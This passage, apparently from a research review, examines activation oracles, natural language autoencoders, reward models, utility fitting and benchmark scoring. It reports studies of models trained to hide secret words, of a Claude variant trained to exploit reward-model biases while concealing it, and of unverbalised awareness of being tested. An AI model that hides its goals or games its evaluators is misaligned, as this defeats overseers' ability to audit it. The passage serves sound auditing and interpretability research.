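The reconstructions were nearly word for word when the model had the activations for every token, as LIT does. Reconstructions from a single token's activations kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

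LIT could therefore have scored 0.64 by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The tie doesn't prove that it did, because the target and the verbalizer encode the same facts about currencies and sports. On Llama 3, LIT scored higher than the text-only baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and lower on the origins of foods (0.45 against 0.58). LIT's lead on sports may not come from the target's knowledge, since Li and colleagues checked only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which penalises the wordier baseline.

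### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They made three versions of this dataset, PersonaQA. In the first, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The third uses fictional names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria, who plays Zephyrball.

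For each version, they trained a target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then gave the model the prompt "My name is" followed by a name, and passed its activations to a verbalizer that had not been trained on these texts. The table gives accuracy in identifying the person's country.

| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
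| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fictional | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The other two versions make it very unlikely that LIT recovered what the target learned. When the attributes were shuffled, LIT named the country that suited the person's name 94 percent of the time, and the country the target had learned 3 percent of the time. The first version alone would have suggested the opposite, because LIT scored twice as high on it as the text-only baseline.

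Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers often report their own knowledge. Their results support this, but two other explanations are possible. The target was also a Llama model, and learning that one Mohammad Aziz is French may not have removed its association between the name and Pakistan, so LIT may have read that association from the target's activations. The target may also have failed to retrieve the person's country while processing "My name is". It completed sentences about the fictional people's countries with 86 percent accuracy, but this shows only that the facts were somewhere in its weights.

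A probe can test whether the facts were in the activations. Li and colleagues trained one on a larger fictional dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. Its accuracy on people outside its training data averaged 0.25. Guessing among ten equally common answers would score 0.10, so this is only weak evidence that the activations contained the facts.

### When only the verbalizer has the facts

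Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer but not the target on fictional people. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero in this setup. Over the six attributes, LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. They attribute these scores to the verbalizer's own knowledge.

Patchscopes' score should be compared with the score from guessing, not with zero. A verbalizer that has learned the list of possible answers can guess, and one guess among ten equally common answers is right 10 percent of the time. If some answers are more common than others, always giving the most common one does better. Patchscopes also gets 32 outputs per question, one for each layer of the verbalizer. If these name only four of the ten answers between them, guessing would score 0.40, slightly more than Patchscopes did. Li and colleagues themselves found that repeated guessing could explain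 most of Patchscopes' success on shuffled sports and games.

LIT gives only one answer, so its results are harder to explain by guessing. Guessing could explain its score of 0.12 for countries, which is close to 0.10, but it could explain the 0.45 for foods only if nearly half the people share a favourite food. The 0.26 for sports doesn't look like recall, because the same model had 97 percent accuracy on the sports of people in its training data before it became a verbalizer.

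With a target that had learned the facts, LIT averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35, slightly less than with the target that hadn't. The target's knowledge therefore didn't raise the scores. This is good evidence that these verbalizers weren't reading the facts from the target, but it doesn't show whether they were recalling facts or guessing.

### Secret words

Activation oracles have done better on planted facts. Torrielli and colleagues used target models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever saying it. The oracle had to name the word from the target's activations on a prompt such as "Hint me".

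The prompts are the same for every secret word, so an oracle cannot work out the word from the text. Without the activations, no method could be right more than one time in 20. Four oracles were right 22 to 43 percent of the time when they wrote a free answer, and 53 to 65 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities each oracle gave to the 20 candidates. The list of candidates supplies some of the answer, but the 5 percent baseline accounts for this.

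The same reasoning doesn't apply to most questions people want to ask an oracle. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call the shortcut of reconstructing the text and answering from it text inversion. To discourage it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on these questions raised their benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.44. Text inversion could still help, because an oracle that is a copy of the target could reconstruct the first part and continue the reasoning itself. But on one task, explaining why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, an oracle beat the original model reading the full text.

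### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

Torrielli and colleagues compared three ways to tell an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. They asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, measured how often 20 sampled answers agreed, and used the probabilities of the 20 candidate words. The table gives the AUROC for each method, here the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

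| Oracle | Written number | Agreement | Candidate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The written numbers were useless, and Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement among samples was much better. In a similar test by Bauer and colleagues, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent but discarded four-fifths of the items.

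Agreement may work less well outside this task. Only the activations would lead an oracle to favour the right secret word, so its consistent answers tend to be right. In PersonaQA, a verbalizer could consistently answer that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan because of his name. Agreement would then measure the strength of that association and reveal little about what the target had learned.

### Blind spots

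An oracle can also miss information that the target model does represent. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models, each to hide one of five words. They then trained an oracle on each model's activations, expecting it to specialize in that model's hidden word.

Instead, oracles did worst when they were trained on a model with the same secret. Among models trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

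Some of the 94 percent may come from text inversion, since the activations included those for the target's own hints. But the original oracle also did well when the target wrote uninformative text. And all the oracles read the same activations, so the hints can't explain the difference between the oracles' results.

A probe on the failing oracles' late layers still identified the hidden word well above chance, and removing an oracle's fine-tuning from a group of middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but never helped answer a training question. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret. Still, an auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model could teach it to miss what they are looking for.

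### Rebuilding activations from their description

Training a verbalizer on questions requires answers that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking each description against the activations themselves. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the target model:

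1. The verbalizer receives the activations h for one token and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an estimate of h.
3. Training minimises the average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The share of variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activations. The loss doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalizers drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which saw the text but not the activations. They asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of the text, and acknowledge that this prompt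 "deliberately leads the witness". The autoencoders explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance after this training and 60 to 80 percent after reinforcement learning.

Reconstruction discourages the verbalizer from inventing claims because a false claim can push the estimate away from the true activations. But a claim that barely affects the estimate is barely penalized, and a false one can even improve it. In the earlier example, the activations show only that the text mentions the Eiffel Tower. The verbalizer might add that the text is about Paris, and since the reconstructor also associates the tower with Paris, the addition could bring the estimate closer to the true activations.

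Text inversion is also still possible. The reconstructor is the target's own early layers with a small addition, so an exact copy of the text would let it reconstruct the activation very well. Descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they cannot reproduce all of it, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean historical records included a specific source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that didn't. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those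 related to the topic harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if related false claims help the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text. They could not do the same for claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which are the claims researchers most want a verbalizer for.

Researchers can test such claims by editing a description and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The steering worked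 about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding a direction for "mouse" might produce a mouse whatever the model had planned. A second edit is more convincing. The user had asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did, even though the edit named no number to produce.

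### Auditing models with planted secrets

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. This version had also learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. The descriptions sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it.

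But both halves of the autoencoder began as copies of this altered model, so the verbalizer had the planted knowledge too. The descriptions therefore can't show that the model was representing the study at a particular token, though an auditor can still use them to find out that the model has learned about the study.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied open models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt, then used an autoencoder made for the original model to describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. Because the autoencoder had no training on the secrets, this is much better evidence that the word came from the activations.

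False positives matter as much as successes when researchers use verbalizers to monitor models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test without saying so in writing. They examined descriptions at 50 tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description indicated awareness. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

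A verbalizer might also partly recover the text from the activations and recognise the test itself. Researchers could measure this by giving it activations from a weaker model that had read the same transcripts but couldn't recognise a test, then counting how often the descriptions still mentioned one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from awareness of being tested. The share of flagged responses rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried, even where the model wrote nothing about a test.

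Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety soon. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

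## Reward models and utility scales fitted to choices

Developers also use readouts to train models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common design, a language model with a reward head that is often a single linear layer. Unlike training a probe, training a reward model usually changes the underlying language model as well as the head.

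The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these choices to the scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

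### Fitting a scale to a cycle

Suppose people compare three answers and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. To match this, a Bradley–Terry reward would have to score A above B by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points, and B above C and C above A by the same amount. That is impossible, because A would then score 2.54 points more than itself. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle.

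The fit still gives each answer a score. The table shows its predictions, in percent, for data with 100 comparisons of every pair and for data with only ten comparisons between C and A.

| Choice | People | Fit, equal numbers | Fit, few C–A comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| B over C | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| C over A | 70 | 50 | 22 |

If each pair is compared equally often, all three answers get the same score, which hides strong preferences. If few of the comparisons are between C and A, the fit ranks A first and C last, even though people prefer C to A. This ranking would still match 68 percent of new choices collected in the same proportions, close to the 70 percent maximum for any predictor. A fitted ranking can therefore predict new comparisons with high accuracy even when the preferences form a cycle.

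### Two conclusions from one accuracy

A reward model's accuracy does not necessarily show that the underlying language model already represented quality or human values, or that the raters' preferences form a single scale. The formula supplies a scale even when the preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the same is true of reward models that combine several scores linearly.

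The head and the fine-tuning can make it look as if the language model represented quality. The head learns from labels, as a probe does, and may pick up a cue such as length. Fine-tuning can add features that the language model lacked. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains classifiers on language models' internal states and infers from their accuracy that these states "encode appropriate reward signals". This inference needs the same controls as any other inference from a probe's accuracy.

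Freezing the language model and training only the head rules out fine-tuning as the source of the structure. The head is then an ordinary probe. If fine-tuning the whole model gives much higher accuracy, the fine-tuning may have taught the model something or only made existing information easier to read.

### Scoring an answer without its prompt

A reward model should judge an answer as a reply to its prompt. Mao and colleagues tested whether QRM-Llama3-8B does this by pairing answers from its training data with prompts from other examples. The score differences between preferred and rejected answers stayed centred near their original values, so the reward model could have fitted much of this data from the answers alone.

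This doesn't prove that it relied on a confound. Some faults, such as bad grammar, make an answer worse whatever the prompt, and the prompt is often clear from the answer. It is also unclear how much the scores should differ when both answers are off topic.

Mao and colleagues split the difference between two answers' scores, Δ, into a part that doesn't depend on the prompt, Δ₀, and a remainder that does. They choose Δ₀ so that 1 / (1 + e^(Δ₀ − Δ)) averages one half over the prompts that could have led to these answers. If Δ is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, equally likely prompt, then Δ₀ is 2 and the remainders are +1 and −1. They acknowledge that a reward model's scores may not actually divide into such a sum.

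A cleaner test gives the same two answers opposite labels under different prompts. Mao and colleagues created such data by adding a request for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the rejected answer the better one. A scorer that ignores the prompt must get exactly one of the two cases right. After ordinary training on the mixed data, average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, was 46.4 percent, compared with 52.0 percent after training on the original data alone. When they postponed training on pairs with a large prompt-free difference, accuracy with the mixed data rose to 51.6 percent. Under ordinary training, the scorer had apparently confused the two sets of labels because it did not take the added request into account.

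### Length and style

The simplest baseline for a reward model is a rule that always prefers the longer answer. Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which this rule is right 80 percent of the time, so a reward model that scores 80 percent on it may have learned nothing else. They also had reward models choose the best of 32 answers and measured how often a judge preferred the chosen answer to a reference answer. Correcting for length lowered this rate from 45.1 to 35.8 percent for an ordinary reward model, and from 48.3 to 44.7 percent for one trained with their method.

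RM-Bench, another benchmark, varies style separately from correctness. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs. The table compares accuracies from *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) with those of a hypothetical scorer that uses only style.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
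|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only (invented) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Answer probability, no reward training | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |

The scores on normal pairs show that these scorers detect more than style. But Skywork's reward model does slightly worse than chance on the hard pairs, 42 points below its score on the easy ones. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found a related weakness in reward models for reasoning, which relied heavily on complete steps and learned patterns.

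Another approach keeps such cues from the head. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the activations into two parts and trains one to carry no information about reward, so that it can absorb features such as length and flattery. The head receives only the other part. This may give a better reward model, but training creates the division, so it doesn't show how the original language model represented quality.

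### Reward without reward training

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence here that language models already contain a reward. Li and colleagues trained no head. They scored each answer y to a prompt x by

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

where π is the language model's probability and V depends only on the prompt. Ranking two answers to the same prompt therefore means ranking them by probability.

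Li and colleagues prove that this score solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem, that of finding a reward for which the training text is optimal behaviour. The proof applies to any text, so a model trained on spam would contain a reward for spam in the same sense. A second theorem limits the error in predicted preferences, assuming that the training text comes from an expert who nearly maximises the true reward. For 500-token answers and α = 1, this limit is uninformative unless the model's log-probabilities are all within 0.004 of the expert's.

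The benchmark is better evidence, since probability could have failed to track which answers were better. But Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained on preference data. The result therefore shows that an instruction-tuned model needs no separate head, but not how much of the reward came from pretraining. Running the same test on the base model would help answer this. Li and colleagues also used the score to train a maths model, whose average on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent, although some models improve even with random rewards.

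The score also depends on the prompt. With a prompt for academic preferences, the model was right on 77 percent of academic comparisons and 53 percent of entertainment comparisons. With a prompt for literature and art, it was right on 63 percent of literature and art comparisons and only 32 percent of academic ones. The same model can thus produce conflicting scales, depending partly on the researcher's prompt.

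### The same preferences on two base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, held the preference data fixed and changed the language model. They first had ten existing reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying models, including versions that had only been pretrained.

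They then trained new reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Roughly 100,000 preferences closed most of it, though a gap between Qwen and the other two remained. Reward models from another group still differed strongly after more than 630,000 preferences, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

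Because the preference data were the same, the difference must come from the base models. This is good evidence that pretraining affects reward scores, but weaker evidence that the base models represent human values. A model can give "Freedom" a high probability because the word often follows such questions in its training text. One-word answers are also unlike most preference data, so the base model may influence their scores more than those of ordinary answers.

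The same choices produced two different scales, so at least one of them contains something that did not come from the raters. This is a problem for anyone who uses a reward model to learn what the raters value.

### Whether the raters share a scale

A group can have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains. If three raters rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No mix of consistent rankings can make all three majorities larger than two-thirds, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority preferences. The 70 percent cycle above would therefore also require some individual raters to be inconsistent.

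Comparisons between pairs of answers may not reveal such a mixture. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairs alone can't identify how preferences are distributed among raters, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers. Testing on held-out raters can still reveal disagreement if researchers report each rater's score. Suppose 60 percent of people always prefer the shorter answer and 40 percent the longer one. A reward model that favours short answers will average 60 percent agreement with new raters, but its score for each rater will be either 100 percent or zero.

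Researchers should also test reward models on answers from sources held out of training. If one language model wrote most of the preferred answers, a reward model can succeed by recognising that model's style, much as the sandbagging classifiers described earlier learned to recognise which model wrote a text.

Cycles can also be measured directly by separating a set of preferences into a part that fits one ranking and a part made of cycles, as Singh and Davidov (2024) do in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. In the 70 percent example, the ranking part is zero. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead built cycles from existing ratings by changing the criterion between comparisons, for instance judging A against B on honesty and B against C on helpfulness. Cycles built this way can test whether a reward model can learn them, but not whether, or how often,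 raters produce them.

Even if the choices contain no cycles, the scale fitted to them may not measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly.

### A language model's own choices

The same kind of formula can be fitted to a language model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, and chose which pairs to ask about as they went.

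They then fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with Bradley–Terry, the evidence for coherence has to come from how well the formula fits. More capable models made more decisive choices, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

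Random choices would form cycles in 25 percent of triples, so the largest models were not choosing at random. But any rule that scores each outcome, such as preferring the shorter description, would produce no cycles, so it is essential to check whether wording affects the choices. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed spelling, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, which makes a rule based on length or spelling unlikely.

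*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fits on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. Accuracy on held-out choices averaged 94.4 percent and was never below 88.9 percent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, which requires a single ranking of seven moral principles such that, for every pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked principle at least 90 percent of the time. A model can fail this standard on a few pairs and still have a high average accuracy.

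*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a different requirement, strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually prefers x to y and y to z, it must prefer x to z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. A model that prefers x to y and y to z 80 percent of the time, but x to z only 60 percent, violates this requirement even though its preferences don't form a cycle. Every model violated the requirement significantly on every dataset, which rules out a single ordering with the same kind of random noise on every outcome.

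The paper presents this as a test of all random utility models, including Thurstone's, but the requirement can fail when outcomes have different variances. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. The Thurstone formula then gives 58 percent for x over y, 92 percent for y over z and only 65 percent for x over z. Mazeika and colleagues allowed variances to differ, so the violations alone don't refute their fit.

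### The missing neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how a model trades one good for another. For each good, they fitted the curve a ln(N) + b to the utility of different quantities N, then found the quantities of different goods that had equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

The curve can turn a small difference in b into a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, the rate is e^(d/a). With d = 0.5, the rate is 1.6 when a is 1, but 12 when a is 0.2. A tenfold rate could therefore mean that the model barely responds to the number of lives, not that it strongly favours one country.

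Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two rating scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that required a preference, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that offered that option. In separate experiments on five models, reversing the order of survey options often changed the models' answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

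The forced choices may still be meaningful despite the neutral answers. GPT-4o might have a weak tendency that appears only when it must choose, or it might have learned to give the neutral answer to questions about the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. But every wording they tried offered only two options, so they could not detect the effect of removing the neutral one. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not fit exchange rates, so neither study directly tests the other's result. A better test would let GPT-4o choose ten American lives, one Japanese life or no preference. If it reliably chose the ten lives, the exchange rate would describe its preferences poorly.

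The order of the options can also affect a model's choices. When choosing between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference, and found that averaging the two orders made the utilities predict held-out choices better. A fixed bias towards "A" that outweighs weak preferences would produce the same pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead treats independence from labels as a condition to test before interpreting choices as stable preferences, and "always A" would fail that test.

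### Whether the scale is in the model

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that the models represent utility internally. But a probe could also do well if the activations only encoded that a fall in poverty is good news and an asteroid impact is bad. One way to test this would be to predict the same utilities from a different model's activations, as in the study of requests for clarification. That baseline might be hard to beat, because Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models have similar utilities.

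Behaviour gives a more direct test. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The scale therefore predicts answers in another format, though these are still statements about imaginary situations. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and found what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between real tasks, cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in language models' revealed preferences.

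## Scoring rules and test setups in model evaluations

A benchmark usually has no trained parameters, but it can still supply the pattern in its results. Someone has to write the prompts, decide which tools and how many tries the model gets, choose a grader, and turn the grades into a number. These choices need different controls.

| Choice | What it can produce | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A sudden jump in ability | Several metrics on the same answers |
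| Tools and memory | A much higher or lower score | The same setup for every model, plus a run with a weaker model or none |
| Wording of questions | A personality trait | Reworded and reversed items |
| Format of test prompts | Apparent awareness of being tested | Test and ordinary prompts in the same formats |

### Jumps that come from the metric

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones, at a size nobody predicted. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match rule gives credit only if all the tokens are right, so the expected score on a ten-token answer is p¹⁰.

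| Probability per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact match stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A short test makes the climb look even more sudden. On 100 questions, the model in the first row would score exactly zero about 91 percent of the time.

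Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect, because a model gets a question right only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between the probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule could explain apparent jumps in ability, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, ability seemed to jump with model size when answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many edits would correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also removed jumps in the LaMDA models by switching from multiple-choice grades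 to the Brier score.

These tests are strong evidence because the models didn't change. A survey of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, is weaker evidence. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps, but they would also account for most jumps if most tasks used them.

Exact match can still be the right metric, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Models may therefore become useful quite suddenly as they get larger, but this doesn't imply a sudden change inside them. A smooth metric can also mislead. If models learned each digit abruptly but at different model sizes, the average accuracy over digits would rise gradually.

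### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once the training loss fell below the same threshold. The scoring rule can't explain this, since the last two metrics are continuous. But the threshold is a level of loss, not a model size, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one on GPT-3.

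*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, the models' scores fell into separate clusters, even when the score was continuous and based on the worst token in each answer. An average over many seeds could therefore rise smoothly even though each run either learned the task or didn't.

The rule for detecting jumps can fail too. The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used for BIG-Bench divides the total change in performance by the size of a typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that disputes their conclusion, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The typical step is 10 points, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, too low to count as a jump despite the last step of 70 points. The survey also reports that jumps persist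 after a change of metric on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

The metric therefore explains some jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists across metrics, data subsets and prompts, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it.

### Requiring the same answer every time

The number of tries matters for the same mathematical reason. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of four closely related easy questions and sampled six answers to each question. If c of the six answers are right, they calculate:

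chance that one answer is right = c/6

chance that at least one of four is right = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4)

chance that all four are right = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If five of the six answers are right, the three scores are 83, 100 and 33 percent, and all three correctly describe the same answers.

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries. They averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers in a family, four per question, had to be right. If errors were independent, the whole-family scores would be only 52 to 72 percent. If the models always failed the same families and no others, the single-try and whole-family scores would be equal. The actual 86 percent lies between these two cases, so the errors cluster in certain families but are not confined to them.

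Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had gotten wrong, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. No one answered the same question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

The grader was another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Claude Fable 5.2 checked the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3 percent as possibly right. This check can't detect wrong answers that the grader accepted.

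### Does the setup reveal ability or add it?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The software around the model, called a harness, shows it each frame and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised long histories. On the public games, this raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

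The effect was even larger for the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on semi-private games for both the standard harness and an adapter that uses OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

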